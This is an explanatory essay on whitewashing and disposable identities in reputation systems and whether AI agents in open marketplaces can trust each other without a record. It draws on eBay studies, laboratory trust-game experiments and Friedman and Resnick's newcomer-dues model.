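# Whitewashing and disposable identities: can AI agents in open marketplaces trust each other without a record?

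## Reputation, disposable names and trust within a session

Whitewashing means abandoning a name with a bad record and returning under a new one. Researchers have studied it since the early years of online auctions. It is now also a concern in markets where AI agents trade. These agents are programs built on language models, and they pursue a goal on someone's behalf by calling tools, sending messages and spending money.

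Suppose an agent writing market reports for a furniture importer needs recent freight rates. It pays an unfamiliar agent four dollars for a file of them, receives invented numbers, and leaves a bad rating. An hour later it needs rates for another route. It avoids the first seller and buys from a different agent that has no ratings. The new file is invented too, because the same person runs both sellers and has stopped using the name that carries the public bad rating.

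Agents can already make purchases of this kind. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes x402, a protocol launched in May 2025, as an early working system for trade between machines. With x402, a program can pay for data or computing time over the ordinary web, using digital tokens. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol lets them find and message one another, but that neither gives a buyer reason to believe a stranger is honest.

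### What a reputation system does

A reputation system collects reports on past conduct under a name and shows them to future partners. *Reputation Systems* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2000) explains the need for one by comparing strangers with people who deal with each other for years. Long-term partners know each other's habits, and each knows that the other can repay a bad turn later. Strangers have no shared past and expect no shared future, so the temptation to cheat is strong. A reputation system lets a buyer read about a seller's past dealings with other people, and the seller knows that future buyers will be able to read about this one.

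eBay's feedback is the plainest example. Under the rules in eBay's *Feedback and seller ratings*, a buyer marks a finished purchase as positive, neutral or negative and may add a short comment. Sellers can give buyers only a positive rating, although in 2000 both sides could mark each other down. The score stands next to the username wherever the site displays it. Behind it lies a profile which, according to eBay's *Feedback profiles*, contains the percentage of positive ratings, recent comments and the date on which the member registered. Anyone who wants to sell must leave the feedback open to everyone.

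Buyers no longer write all of a seller's feedback themselves. Under eBay's *Feedback policy* for Australia, eBay itself has, since March 2026, entered a positive rating when a tracked parcel arrives on time and the buyer has neither reported a problem nor left feedback. Steiner (2026), in *eBay Automated Feedback Gives Amazon Sellers Ideas*, quotes the announcement of a similar arrangement for American sellers from September 2025. Part of a seller's score therefore reflects on-time deliveries that buyers did not comment on.

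Buyers can use a seller's record to estimate how the seller will behave. A bad record also punishes sellers, who lose customers because of it. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) treats reputation as both an informational device and a sanctioning institution. Its example of a sanction is that Uber drivers may lose access to the platform if their rating falls below the company's threshold.

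Punishing a bad seller on eBay depends on other buyers, because the injured buyer can rarely do it alone. *The Digitization of Word of Mouth* (Dellarocas, 2003) cites five months of trading data in which 89% of buyer-seller pairs did business exactly once. Refusing to return is therefore a weak threat, since most buyers would not have returned anyway. The stronger threat is that the next buyer will look at the seller's rating. Studies of eBay sales suggest that buyers do, though they disagree on how much ratings affect prices.

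Information about a partner's past behavior has measurable value in itself to AI agents. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), language-model agents played a series of puzzle games with a partner whose answers they could verify. Each check cost a coin, and an unchecked wrong answer could be fatal. The agents checked a partner that had been right in earlier games far less often than one with no history, though a single early failure by the partner largely prevented this reduction. An agent that remembers nothing has to spend coins on the same checks in every game. The agents relied on their own memory of the partner, however, which is simpler than a public rating.

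### The name and the operator

A name here means the account, key or registry entry that identifies an agent to others and carries its ratings. An operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent and keeps its gains, whatever name the agent uses. The freight-rate seller's operator used two names and received the four dollars, while buyers rated only the name they dealt with.

Conventional platforms back reputation scores with other ways to hold users accountable. Gatta and colleagues note that the company can suspend an account, keep its transaction history, demand a verified means of payment or business documents, and sometimes check a customer's legal identity as a bank does. A seller who misbehaves there risks exclusion and a lawsuit as well as a low score. An agent that trades under a key it generated itself, with no verified person behind the key, may risk only a low score.

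A rating deters cheating only if the re-entry cost, together with any other penalty, exceeds what the operator gains by cheating. The re-entry cost is everything an operator loses or pays in returning to business under a new name. Gatta and colleagues stress that this is more than the price of the name. It includes the custom that the old record would have brought in, the work of building another record, and any permanent loss of access to buyers, so it can be high even where registration is free. A seller who gains four dollars by cheating loses overall if it then needs a month of cut-price sales to win back buyers, but the seller in the example found a buyer within the hour.

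Some agents may have no operator to punish. Hu and colleagues accept that most of today's services have identifiable operators who can bear consequences, but they also describe blockchain agents that control their own funds and agents that keep running after their makers have abandoned them. They expect such cases to become more common. A bad rating may still warn buyers about such an agent, but its value as a punishment is doubtful.

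### Whitewashing, Sybil attacks and leaving the market

Changing a username is whitewashing only if the record is left behind. On eBay, the feedback score moves to the new name, and a member can make the change only once every 30 days, according to How-To Geek's *How to Change Your eBay Username*. Friedman and Resnick (2001) noted the same rule in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* but doubted that it achieved much, since a member could still whitewash by registering again with a new email address, leaving no trace of the earlier comments.

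The textbook chapter *Attacks and Defences* describes the profitable version of whitewashing. A seller behaves perfectly through many small sales, earns a high score, makes one very large sale, keeps the money without delivering, and leaves. The seller then rejoins under another invented name. This is easier when joining costs little and buyers treat a new name almost as well as an old one with a good record. Buyers control the second condition, and they usually respond by treating every new name worse until it has a good record. Honest newcomers are then treated worse because of the cheats, a burden known as newcomer dues.

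Buyers can whitewash as well as sellers. In *Trustworthy mobile edge caching* (2026), a study of networks in which servers near the user store and share data, either the server or the customer's device may re-enter under a new identity to reset its reputation. Hu and colleagues use the term "clean-slate laundering" for discarding a software agent with a damaged reputation and starting a fresh instance, which takes seconds.

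Like whitewashing, a Sybil attack exploits names that are easy to create, but the attacker uses many of them at the same time to gain influence. An operator with fifty accounts can give its own seller fifty good ratings or a competitor fifty bad ones. *Attacks and Defences* adds another use, in which the accounts vote down the victim of a fraud so that nobody believes the complaint. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a threat analysis for autonomous agents, describes the attack as one adversary controlling a swarm of individually valid agent identities, so checking them one by one would reveal nothing wrong.

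A whitewasher needs only one name at a time and replaces it to escape a true record, whereas a Sybil attacker wants to create a false one. The two attacks also need different defences. Ignoring all ratings from unknown accounts would weaken a Sybil attack, but it wouldn't affect the freight-rate seller, because that seller never asked anyone for a good rating.

Whitewashing differs from cheating once and leaving the market for good. A whitewasher returns under new names and cheats one partner after another, none of whom recognize it. An operator that never comes back gains nothing from a new name, and a fixed identity would not deter it, because it has no future sales to lose. Friedman and Resnick keep this second problem out of their model by assuming that players do not know in advance when they will leave. They mention one remedy from the economist Tadelis: if a departing trader can privately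 sell a well-regarded name, it has a reason to protect that name's reputation until it leaves.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Economists study these incentives with a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Imagine two agents that agree to swap data files. Preparing a proper file costs the sender 1, and a proper file is worth 2 to the receiver. Each agent must choose, without seeing the other's choice, between sending a proper file (cooperating) and sending junk at no cost (cheating). The payoffs are those that Friedman and Resnick use, with the first agent's payoff given first:

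| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 1, 1 | -1, 2 |
| **First agent cheats** | 2, -1 | 0, 0 |

An agent that cheats gets 2 instead of 1 if the other agent cooperates, and 0 instead of -1 if the other agent cheats. Cheating is better in both cases, so two agents that meet once and care only about their own payoff both cheat and get 0, although each could have gotten 1 if both had cooperated. Friedman and Resnick concede that many real dealings are not pure cases of the game. A sale for money is not quite one either, but a seller who can deliver junk faces the same temptation to cheat.

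A record changes what an operator can earn by cheating, because it links one meeting to the next. Suppose an operator has three meetings, with partners who cooperate with any name whose record is clean and cheat any name whose record is bad. An honest operator earns 1 each time, for a total of 3. An operator that cheats at the first meeting and keeps its name earns 2, then at most 0 in each later meeting because its partners cheat it in return, so it ends at least one point behind the honest operator. If it instead takes a new name with a clean record after each meeting, it can cheat all three partners, earning 2 each time for a total of 6, while each partner loses 1.

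Hu and colleagues cite a related threshold from Nowak and Sigmund, two theorists of the evolution of cooperation. People will keep helping strangers to earn a good reputation only if the probability of knowing a partner's reputation is greater than the cost of helping divided by its benefit. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, that probability must exceed one half. Free names lower it, especially for cheaters. In Friedman and Resnick's setting, each player decides whether to keep its record, and the players that cheated have the most reason to drop theirs.

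### Trust without a record

If operators can discard records at will, one response is to stop keeping them and decide whether to trust an agent anew in each session. A session is a continuous series of one or more exchanges between two agents, after which neither can recognise the other. It could be the purchase of one file or a week of hourly deliveries. Per-session trust is based only on what happens or is guaranteed within the session.

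Trust without a record is plausible because trust and reputation are separate things. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as a private threshold that the delegating agent sets for each task. A history is one way to reach that threshold, though even an excellent history can fall short when the stakes are high. An agent with no history might reach it by other means.

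Per-session trust has two meanings, and evidence for one does not carry over to the other. It can mean learning from conduct inside the session. The importer's agent might buy ten freight rates for a few cents, compare them with prices it can confirm, and order the full file only if they match. This is starting small, where the stakes rise only after good conduct. The buyer still relies on the seller's honesty but has some evidence for it, and the seller has a reason to behave as long as it can expect better orders.

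Trust can also mean guarantees that make the other side's honesty unnecessary. The importer's agent might put its four dollars in escrow, where a third party or a program holds the payment until the buyer accepts or refuses the work. Or it might deal only with sellers that have put up a stake, a deposit they lose if they are found to have cheated. The buyer then doesn't need to form an opinion of the seller, but it does have to rely on whoever holds the money and judges the file. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) includes such guarantees alongside reputation in its six bases for trust between agents: brief, claim, proof, stake, reputation and constraint. Hu and colleagues go further, arguing that reputation cannot work for language-model agents at all and that designers should ask which constraints would make it unnecessary.

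*Synergy* (2026), which presents a general-purpose agent for an open web of agents, takes the opposing view. It argues that agents need lasting identities to delegate based on track records, and that without them every interaction starts from scratch and every relationship ends with the session. The puzzle experiment gives this view some support, since the agents there paid for more checks when they had no history to go on.

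In the three-meeting example, a whitewasher earned 6 by changing names. If nobody keeps a record and partners simply cooperate, an operator earns the same 6 by cheating three times under one name. Friedman and Resnick compare changing a name to walking out on a partner in markets where the next partner knows nothing of the past. In the models of such markets that they cite, cooperation lasts only if starting over carries a penalty, such as having to begin every new relationship with low stakes. Abolishing the record makes whitewashing pointless. Whether it also removes the gain from cheating and starting again, or only moves the attack to another point in the dealing, depends on what replaces the record within the session.

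## What a record is worth to a seller, and what happens when it can be erased

Researchers have tried to measure what a good record is worth on eBay by comparing the prices that sellers with better and worse feedback get. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) lists 15 earlier attempts, with mixed results. In one of them, golf-club sellers with more than 675 positive comments earned about $46 more per sale than new sellers, over a tenth of the average price. Three others found no benefit from positive feedback. In nearly all these studies, the effect of feedback is hard to isolate, because experienced sellers, who have more of it, also tend to write better descriptions, answer questions faster and perhaps stock better goods, and buyers may be paying for any of these.

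### One dealer under eight names

To separate the effect of a seller's record from that of the seller, Resnick and colleagues ran an experiment with John Swanson, a dealer in old postcards and a co-author of the study. Swanson's eBay account had a net score (positive ratings minus negative ones) above 2,000, with only one negative rating. He opened seven new accounts with no feedback and made up 200 pairs of lots, matched by subject and value. He listed one lot in each pair, chosen at random, under his established name and the other under a new one, in different weeks. Swanson gave every buyer the same service. A typical lot was a few dozen Valentine cards with a starting price of about $10.

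Two pairs dropped out because of a pricing mistake. In the other 198, the established name sold 63% of its lots and the new names 56%. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established name, or about $1.20 on a $15 lot, but the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about zero to 18%. Repeat customers, who could rely more on their own good experience and less on the public score, may explain some or all of the difference. People who had left feedback for Swanson before the experiment accounted for 24% of the bidding under the established name and 11% under the new ones.

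The premium gives a rough idea of the re-entry cost on eBay at the time. Suppose a dealer takes $15 for a lot, keeps the cards, which are worth $12 to the dealer, and abandons the name. If each later sale under a new name brings in $1.20 less, ten sales wipe out the gain. A dealer who cheats one buyer of $500 could make more than 400 such sales before losing the gain. The total loss also depends on how quickly a new name catches up. Swanson's new accounts collected up to 17 positive ratings each over the twelve weeks, and the price gap did not measurably narrow. Resnick and colleagues had no figures for what sellers gain by cheating or how many sales it takes to build a strong record, so they could not determine whether the premium was large enough to keep sellers honest.

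In a smaller experiment, Resnick and colleagues tested how bad ratings affect a new seller's sales and prices. Using invented buyer accounts, they bought from three of their own new seller accounts and left one or two negative comments on each, saying the goods did not match the description. They then listed 35 more pairs of lots. The accounts with negative comments sold 14 lots and the clean accounts sold 16, and prices showed no penalty either. The sample is small. The researchers suspect that most buyers looked only at the net score on the listing page and never opened the profile.

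Those buyers missed a useful warning. The team also cites eBay sales from one day in 1999 by sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings. Sellers with one earlier neutral or negative rating received another on 2.5% of their sales, while sellers with none received one on 0.7%. If buyers don't read bad ratings, sellers have no reason to escape them by taking a new identity.

### After the first negative rating

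Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers over time and found a much larger effect. A seller's weekly sales grew by 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week after it. Further negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first, and each did much less damage.

A change in eBay's display may explain part of the difference from the postcard experiment. Resnick and colleagues report that, in an earlier version of this work, the share of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began showing a percentage beside the score in 2003. The 2004 working paper by Cabral and Hortacsu also offers a reason why complaints speed up. In their model, a seller who has lost a clean record has less to protect and makes less effort. The sales histories fit that account, but a seller whose business was already failing might produce the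 same pattern.

eBay sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and just before leaving, sellers received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. Under the model, some of them may come back under a new identity, but sales histories cannot show whether they do, because a returning seller appears as one departure and one ordinary new seller. A seller whose record ends after a run of complaints could be a failed business, a cheat who left for good, or a cheat who registered again under a new identity.

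Ratings also miss much of buyers' dissatisfaction. Resnick and colleagues report that sellers received negative feedback in about 1% of transactions, while Wibral (2014), in *Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems*, cites an estimate that up to 21% of eBay buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied. Wibral adds that even if researchers could identify sellers who return under new identities, they would still need to compare the same rating system with and without identity changes, which is extremely difficult in a real market.

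### A laboratory market with erasable ratings

Wibral therefore built such markets in a laboratory at the University of Bonn, with 288 students who played the trust game. A buyer and a seller each start a round with 10 points. The buyer sends the seller any whole number of points from 0 to 10, and the experimenter triples the amount. The seller then sends back as much or as little as they like. If the buyer sends 6, the seller receives 18. If the seller sends back 9, the buyer gains 3, a return of 50%. If the seller sends back nothing, the seller keeps all 18. The amount sent measures the buyer's trust, and the percentage return measures the seller's trustworthiness.

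Each group of six buyers and six sellers played for 20 rounds. A computer paired them at random, and nobody met the same person twice in a row. After every exchange, the buyer had to rate the seller positive, neutral or negative. The seller's next buyer saw the most recent rating and the totals before deciding how much to send. Half of each group began in the first round. The others joined in rounds 4, 8 and 13, so buyers knew that some sellers really were new.

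The two markets with ratings differed in a single rule. In one, profiles were permanent. In the other, sellers could erase their profile before any round at no cost, and the buyer then saw only the label "new player", which genuine newcomers also carried. A third market had no ratings. Each market had 96 participants, and the averages were as follows:

| | Permanent profiles | Erasable profiles | No ratings |
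|---|---|---|---|
| Points sent by buyers (out of 10) | 7.04 | 6.00 | 5.16 |
| Buyers' return | 61% | 36% | 16% |
| Points sent to sellers shown as new | 7.38 | 4.88 | n/a |
| Buyers' earnings per round | 14.49 | 12.33 | 11.07 |
| Sellers' earnings per round | 19.58 | 19.67 | 19.25 |

The option to erase profiles seriously hurt buyers, while sellers earned about the same in both markets. Buyers sent nothing in 15% of rounds, compared with 8% when profiles were permanent. Sellers who had received points kept all of them 15.3% of the time, compared with 8.8% with permanent profiles. Buyers also rated sellers more leniently when profiles could be erased, tending to give a negative rating only for returns below 19%, rather than below 59%.

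Sellers erased their profiles in 28.4% of rounds, usually when a new profile would bring them more points. Sellers with one more negative rating than positive ones received 3.29 points on average, while a "new player" received 4.88. Of the sellers with that one extra negative rating, 86% erased, accounting for 63% of all erasures. Another quarter of erasures came from sellers with equal numbers of good and bad ratings, who already received 4.89 points and so gained nothing immediate by erasing. Roughly, sellers either erased at most once and gave buyers good returns, or erased repeatedly and gave back little.

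As a result, nine out of ten sellers shown as new had erased a record. Buyers made 40% on genuine newcomers and lost 10% on the rest. Buyers could not tell the two apart, so honest newcomers received a third less than they would have with permanent profiles.

Theory predicts this distrust of newcomers and shows that it can be strong enough to make cheating unprofitable. Wibral's buyers were more trusting than that, and kept sending sellers shown as new nearly half of what they had, even though they lost points on them on average. So sellers with mostly bad ratings earned 20.74 points per round, while those with mostly good ratings earned 18.39. With permanent profiles, the two groups' earnings did not differ significantly.

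However, buyers profited in the erasable market, making an average return of 36%, more than twice the return without ratings. The remaining profiles were still informative because erasing a profile could not give a seller a good record. Buyers made 52% on sellers who had kept their profiles. Honest sellers also had a reason to keep them, since a seller with one more positive rating than negative ones received 6.79 points, about 2 more than a new seller.

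The evidence that erasable ratings raise returns compared with no ratings is weaker than the evidence that erasure lowers them. When Wibral treated each group of 12 as a single observation, the difference in returns between erasable ratings and no ratings was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Regressions using the individual rounds gave p-values of 0.09 and 0.05. For the fall in returns caused by erasure, the p-value was 0.06 in the group-level test and 0.02 in the regressions. Buyers did not send significantly more points with erasable ratings than with none.

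The students may also have been more trustworthy than AI agents would be. In the last round, when a good rating could no longer benefit them, 11 of the 34 sellers who received points still gave the buyer a return of at least 50%. An agent whose operator set it to maximize profit might not show that restraint. However, a buying agent might learn faster than the students did to send nothing to a "new player", which would make erasing a record less profitable but shut out honest newcomers.

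### Ratings and lasting partners

Trading with the same partner repeatedly is an older way to keep sellers honest. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004), in *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, compared it with ratings in a simpler game. The buyer and seller each start with 35 points, which they keep if the buyer doesn't order. The buyer can spend all 35 on an item that is worth 50 to the buyer and costs the seller 20 to supply. If the buyer orders and the seller ships, each ends with 50 points. If the seller keeps the payment without shipping, the seller ends with 70 and the buyer with 0.

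Participants traded for 30 rounds in one of three markets. In the strangers market, a buyer and a seller met at most once, and the buyer knew nothing about the seller's past. Partners also changed in the feedback market, but buyers saw a truthful history of whether the seller had shipped. In the partners market, the same two people traded in every round.

Standard game theory implies that the feedback and partners markets should do equally well, because a seller has the same reason to ship whether the next buyer is the same person or a stranger who knows what happened. In the experiment, however, the partners market completed 1.8 times as large a share of the possible trades as the feedback market, which in turn completed 2.8 times as large a share as the strangers market. *What's really in a Name?* (Wehrli, Hangartner and Abraham, 2007) reprints these results.

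Bolton and colleagues explain the gap between trading with feedback and trading with a lasting partner by who benefits from trust. A buyer who takes a chance on an unknown seller learns something about them. With a lasting partner, the buyer can use that knowledge in the next round. With feedback, the knowledge mostly helps other buyers, so each buyer has less reason to take the chance.

A long session between two agents resembles the partners market because each agent can respond to the other's conduct in the next exchange. But the partners in the experiment stayed together for all 30 rounds, while an agent in an open market can cheat once and then trade with someone else.

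Wehrli and colleagues ran a similar game with students in Bern and found that ratings changed the sellers' behavior far more than the buyers'. Sellers shipped 46% of orders without ratings and 76% when buyers could rate them. Buyers placed orders in about 77% of rounds either way. When both sides could rate each other and see the other's rating first, as on eBay at the time, sellers shipped 65%.

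Wibral also repeated the erasure test with the game from Bolton and colleagues, using 48 people in each market. Buyers ordered 81% of the time when sellers' histories were permanent and 67% when sellers could erase them. Sellers shipped 88% of orders with permanent histories and 69% with erasable ones. Sellers shown as new received orders from 96% of the buyers they met when histories were permanent and from 52% when they were erasable. The damage from erasable records therefore does not depend on the rules of the trust game.

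### Charging people to hide

If free erasure causes the harm, charging for it might reduce the harm. *Endogenous Reputation Formation* (Kamei, 2015) tested this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma at the University of Michigan. Students played in groups of four and were paired at random each round. If both players cooperated, each got 25 points, and if both cheated, each got 10. If only one cheated, the cheater got 30 and the partner got 5. The game had a 95% chance of continuing after each round, for an expected length of 20 rounds, and each student played five games with different people.

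Every player had an identification number. In some versions of the experiment, players could hide it before a round, so that the partner knew only that the other player was one of the three remaining members of the group. What they did in that round then stayed off their record. Hiding was free in some versions and cost 2 points per round in others. Kamei also varied whether only the partner or the whole group could see a player's recorded choices. The percentages below are the shares of choices in which players cooperated:

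| Who saw the record | Hiding impossible | Hiding free | Hiding cost 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner only | 61.6% | 29.7% | 67.0% |
| Whole group | 76.0% | 57.4% | 72.9% |

When hiding was free, players hid 39.5% of the time if only their partner saw the record and 30.0% of the time if the whole group did. When hiding cost 2 points, these rates fell to 3.3% and 2.9%, and cooperation returned to about the level Kamei found when nobody could hide. When hiding was free and only the partner saw the record, cooperation was slightly below the 33.4% in a market where players had no information about each other.

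Even after paying to hide, a player who cheated a cooperating partner made 28 points, 3 more than by cooperating. Kamei suggests that the charge also worked as a signal, because a partner might be more suspicious of someone who pays to hide than of someone who hides for free. Partners were much less likely to cooperate with a player who concealed the number. They had good reason, since when hiding was free and only the partner saw the record, players who hid cooperated just 4.9% of the time.

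The result does not apply directly to the price of a new name. In Kamei's experiment, players could see when someone was hiding, and the groups had no newcomers who could be confused with a hidden player. The charge was also due every round and equaled two-fifths of the 5 points a player gained by cheating a cooperating partner. If the freight-rate seller gained four dollars from each invented file, a proportional charge would be $1.60 per sale. A single registration fee of $1.60 would be a weaker deterrent if the seller could cheat many buyers under one name before the bad ratings appeared. Kamei also cautions that a charge may keep some honest users from joining.

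### How eBay links accounts

At the time of the postcard experiment, eBay marked every new account, including those opened by returning members, with a sunglasses icon for 30 days. Resnick and colleagues noted that eBay pursued fraud but did not itself penalize a bad reputation.

eBay's rules now reach beyond the single account. Under eBay's *Using multiple accounts policy overview*, a member may have several accounts but may not open a new one, or use another existing one, to avoid a restriction. On its Canadian site, eBay adds that when it restricts one account it may apply similar restrictions to the member's other linked accounts. It expects members to bring an account back into good standing before they continue to trade through the others. Anyone who believes that eBay has linked their account by mistake can appeal.

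According to an older page for export sellers, eBay keeps sellers' names, mail and IP addresses and bank details, and uses them to connect new accounts with restricted or suspended ones. eBay can therefore act against the operator as well as the username, apart from any legal duty to verify who its sellers are. A suspended seller who wants to return unnoticed needs different bank details and a different address as well as a new username, which makes re-entry harder.

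However, these rules concern restrictions, and a poor rating is not necessarily one. A seller with bad comments but an account in good standing appears free to open a second account. eBay might know that the same person runs both, but a buyer looking at the second account sees a new seller.

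## Why newcomers pay when names are free

When sellers in Wibral's laboratory market could erase their ratings, honest newcomers were worse off because buyers could not tell them from returning cheats. Friedman and Resnick studied whether a market could welcome newcomers and still keep traders honest. They proved that when names are free, no arrangement does much better than one in which newcomers accept worse treatment until they have a record. They also calculated how much everyone loses as a result.

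### The model

The market in the model has M players. In each period, they meet in random pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma from the file-swap example, in which cheating always earns 1 point more than cooperating. At the end of the period, a share α (alpha) of the players leaves and the same number of new players arrives. If α is 0.1, a player stays for ten periods on average, but nobody knows in advance when they will leave.

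Before any period, a player may take a new name for free. A public history shows what every name has done and to whom, but not who is behind it, so a player who returns under a new name looks exactly like a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick assumed that this history is complete and truthful to isolate the effect of name changes, although they knew that real ratings have gaps. eBay's founder, for example, had urged members to leave negative comments when a trade deserved them, apparently because members feared getting them in return.

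Players also make mistakes. With a small probability ε, a player who means to cooperate cheats instead, or the reverse, perhaps because of a wrong keystroke or a dropped connection. With the same probability, a player accidentally loses their name and has to start again with a new one. A few malicious players who enjoyed harming others would have much the same effect as these mistakes.

Friedman and Resnick looked for rules that self-interested players would follow, meaning that nobody could earn more by breaking the rule while everyone else kept to it. They compared these rules by the average points per player per period, which is 1 if everyone always cooperates and 0 if everyone always cheats.

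### Punishing only the last cheat

When players cannot change their names, a mild rule is enough to sustain cooperation. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule in the previous period, and they cheat anyone who broke it. An offender returns to good standing by cooperating while being cheated.

Cheating under this rule earns 1 extra point now. In the next period, the offender gets -1 instead of 1, a loss of 2, unless they have already left the market. The expected loss is therefore 2(1 - α), or 1.8 points when α is 0.1, which is more than the 1 point gained. Friedman and Resnick show that the rule still holds despite mistakes whenever α is below 0.3 and the error rate ε is below 10%. They also show that the average payoff is then at least 1 - 2ε, or 0.98 with one mistake in a hundred choices.

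Free names defeat the rule, because everyone cooperates with newcomers and the offender can drop the old name before the punishment arrives.

### Punishing everybody

If players cannot find the offender, they can punish the whole market. Suppose that once anyone has cheated, everyone cheats forever. A cheater cannot escape this punishment by taking a new name. Cheating gains a player 1 extra point now but loses them 1 point in every later period, and when α is 0.1 there are nine such periods on average. Nobody therefore has a reason to cheat, newcomers can expect cooperation from their first meeting, and the average payoff is 1 even though names are free.

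This works only if nobody ever makes a mistake. In a market of 1,000 players who each make a mistake 1% of the time, about ten cheat by accident in the first period. Cooperation then ends for good, and the long-run average payoff is 0. Friedman and Resnick add that someone would probably cheat for fun if a single malicious act could bring down a whole society.

Players could end the punishment after a few periods and go back to cooperating. In a large market, however, new mistakes would set it off again as soon as it ended. Under a gentler rule, players would distrust newcomers only after a period in which someone cheated, and welcome them otherwise. But with 1,000 players and a 1% error rate, only about one period in 23,000 would pass without a mistake, so newcomers would almost never benefit.

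### How newcomer dues work

Newcomer dues still work when players make mistakes because they make every new name less valuable than an old one in good standing. Under Friedman and Resnick's "paying your dues" strategy, newcomers cooperate with each other, and so do veterans, the players whose names have a history. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer must cooperate, but the veteran sometimes cheats. The rule permits this, so the veteran stays in good standing. The newcomer becomes a veteran in the next period. Players who break the rule can expect everyone to cheat them under their current name, so they do better to take a new one and risk paying dues again.

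Veterans need to demand dues only often enough to make cheating unprofitable. Before each period in the model, a public random number determines whether they do. The required frequency follows from what a cheat gains and loses. A simple example is a large market with α at 0.1 and no mistakes.

Cheating earns 1 extra point. The cheat then has a 90% chance of still being in the market in the next period, now as a newcomer. If it is a period in which veterans demand dues, the cheat has a 90% chance of meeting a veteran and getting -1 instead of 1. In the remaining 10% of cases, the cheat meets another newcomer and gets 1, but under the old name could have collected dues and gotten 2. The average loss in such a period is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 points, or 1.71 after allowing for the chance that the cheat has left. Veterans must therefore demand dues in 1/1.71, or about 58%, of their meetings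 with newcomers. In general, the frequency is

1 / ((1 - α)(2 - α)).

Each time a veteran collects dues, the pair earns 1 point in total instead of 2. In any period, 90% of the players are veterans, 10% of those meet a newcomer, and 58% of those meetings involve dues, so about 5.3% of players cheat. The average payoff falls from 1 to about 0.947. The general formula is

1 - α / (2 - α).

In the first period, a newcomer earns slightly less than zero on average, about 1.05 points below what full cooperation would bring. A player who stays for the expected ten periods recovers half of this by collecting dues from later arrivals, leaving a net loss of about 0.53 points. A player who leaves after one period recovers none of it, so the system is hardest on honest players who need the market only briefly.

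The same formulas show what happens at other rates of turnover:

| Share of players replaced each period (α) | Average stay | Veteran-newcomer meetings with dues | Average payoff per period | Loss per player over an average stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 periods | 51% | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 10 periods | 58% | 0.947 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 5 periods | 69% | 0.889 | 0.56 |

Higher turnover hardly changes the loss per player, because an honest player normally enters only once. But the loss matters more because each player has fewer periods over which to spread it.

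Dues depend on the record as much as punishment does. Two newcomers cooperate because a clean first period makes them veterans. If nobody could see what happened in that period, every player would remain a newcomer and lose this reason to cooperate.

### Why no other rule does much better

Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable rule can beat the average payoff under newcomer dues by more than a margin that shrinks as mistakes become rarer and the market grows. They assume a market large enough for at least one mistake in a typical period, which rules out schemes that work only if nobody ever makes one. With fixed names, the corresponding limit is 1.

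The proof first requires that veterans expect to earn more than newcomers on average, by enough that nobody gains by cheating and coming back as a newcomer. A large market cannot meet this requirement by treating newcomers badly only after someone has cheated on purpose, because one deliberate cheat adds little to the many accidental ones and barely changes how veterans treat the next group of newcomers. A cheater who returns can therefore expect the usual treatment, so that treatment has to be bad enough to deter cheating.

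The other idea is that veterans can create this difference with the least total loss by cheating newcomers. When a veteran cheats a newcomer, the newcomer loses 2 points and the veteran gains 1, so a gap of 3 opens between them for a net loss of 1. If two newcomers cheated each other instead, each would lose only 1 point, but their total loss would be 2 and no veteran would gain anything. Any rule that comes close to the best possible payoff must therefore work much like dues, with nearly all the cheating done by veterans to newcomers. For the same reason, letting newcomers build a reputation by starting small is less efficient in this model.

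The exact figures depend on the payoffs in the game. If a cheat could win far more than 1 extra point, as in a $500 sale, the dues would have to be heavier or last longer. The theorem also applies only when names are free. Friedman and Resnick discuss entry fees and identifiers limited to one per person as ways to change that.

The theorem also requires α to be below 0.3, so it does not cover a market in which most operators come for one or two deals. Dues work less well in such a market anyway. According to the formula that assumes no mistakes, once α passes about 0.38, dues would not deter cheating even if veterans demanded them from every newcomer they met, because a cheat would be too likely to leave, or to meet another newcomer, before paying.

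α is easy to mismeasure because it is the turnover of operators, not names. Suppose that each period 10 of a market's 1,000 operators leave, 10 others join, and 490 existing operators take new names to escape bad ratings. Then 500 new names appear, but α is 0.01, not 0.5. In Wibral's market with erasable profiles, counting new profiles would have overstated the arrival of real newcomers about tenfold.

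### Penalties in file-sharing networks

Computer scientists took up the problem in the early 2000s for peer-to-peer networks such as Gnutella, where people download files from each other's computers without a central authority to keep order. Sending files uses the sender's bandwidth, so many users take files and offer none. In *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems*, Feldman and Chuang cite measurements showing that about 70% of Gnutella users provided no files in 2000 and that 85% were free riders by 2005. A network can give such users worse service, but if names are free, they can rejoin as newcomers.

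*Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems* (Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2004) models a network whose users differ in generosity. A user contributes only if their generosity exceeds the current burden of contributing, which falls as more users contribute. The burden is 2 units if half the users contribute and 4 if a quarter do. When average generosity is too low, the network collapses unless something discourages free riding, such as worse service for free riders. But whitewashers look like newcomers, so the network has to penalize all newcomers to catch them.

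The researchers found that penalizing all newcomers caused a serious drop in the network's performance only when turnover was high. Stoica, Feldman and colleagues (2006), in the journal version, describe the penalty as effective under many scenarios. The table above suggests why turnover matters. One slow download at the start is a minor nuisance for someone who makes a hundred downloads, but it is half the total for someone who makes two. The number of dealings matters more than the time spent in the network, so an agent that makes a thousand purchases in an hour and then shuts down counts as a long-staying customer.

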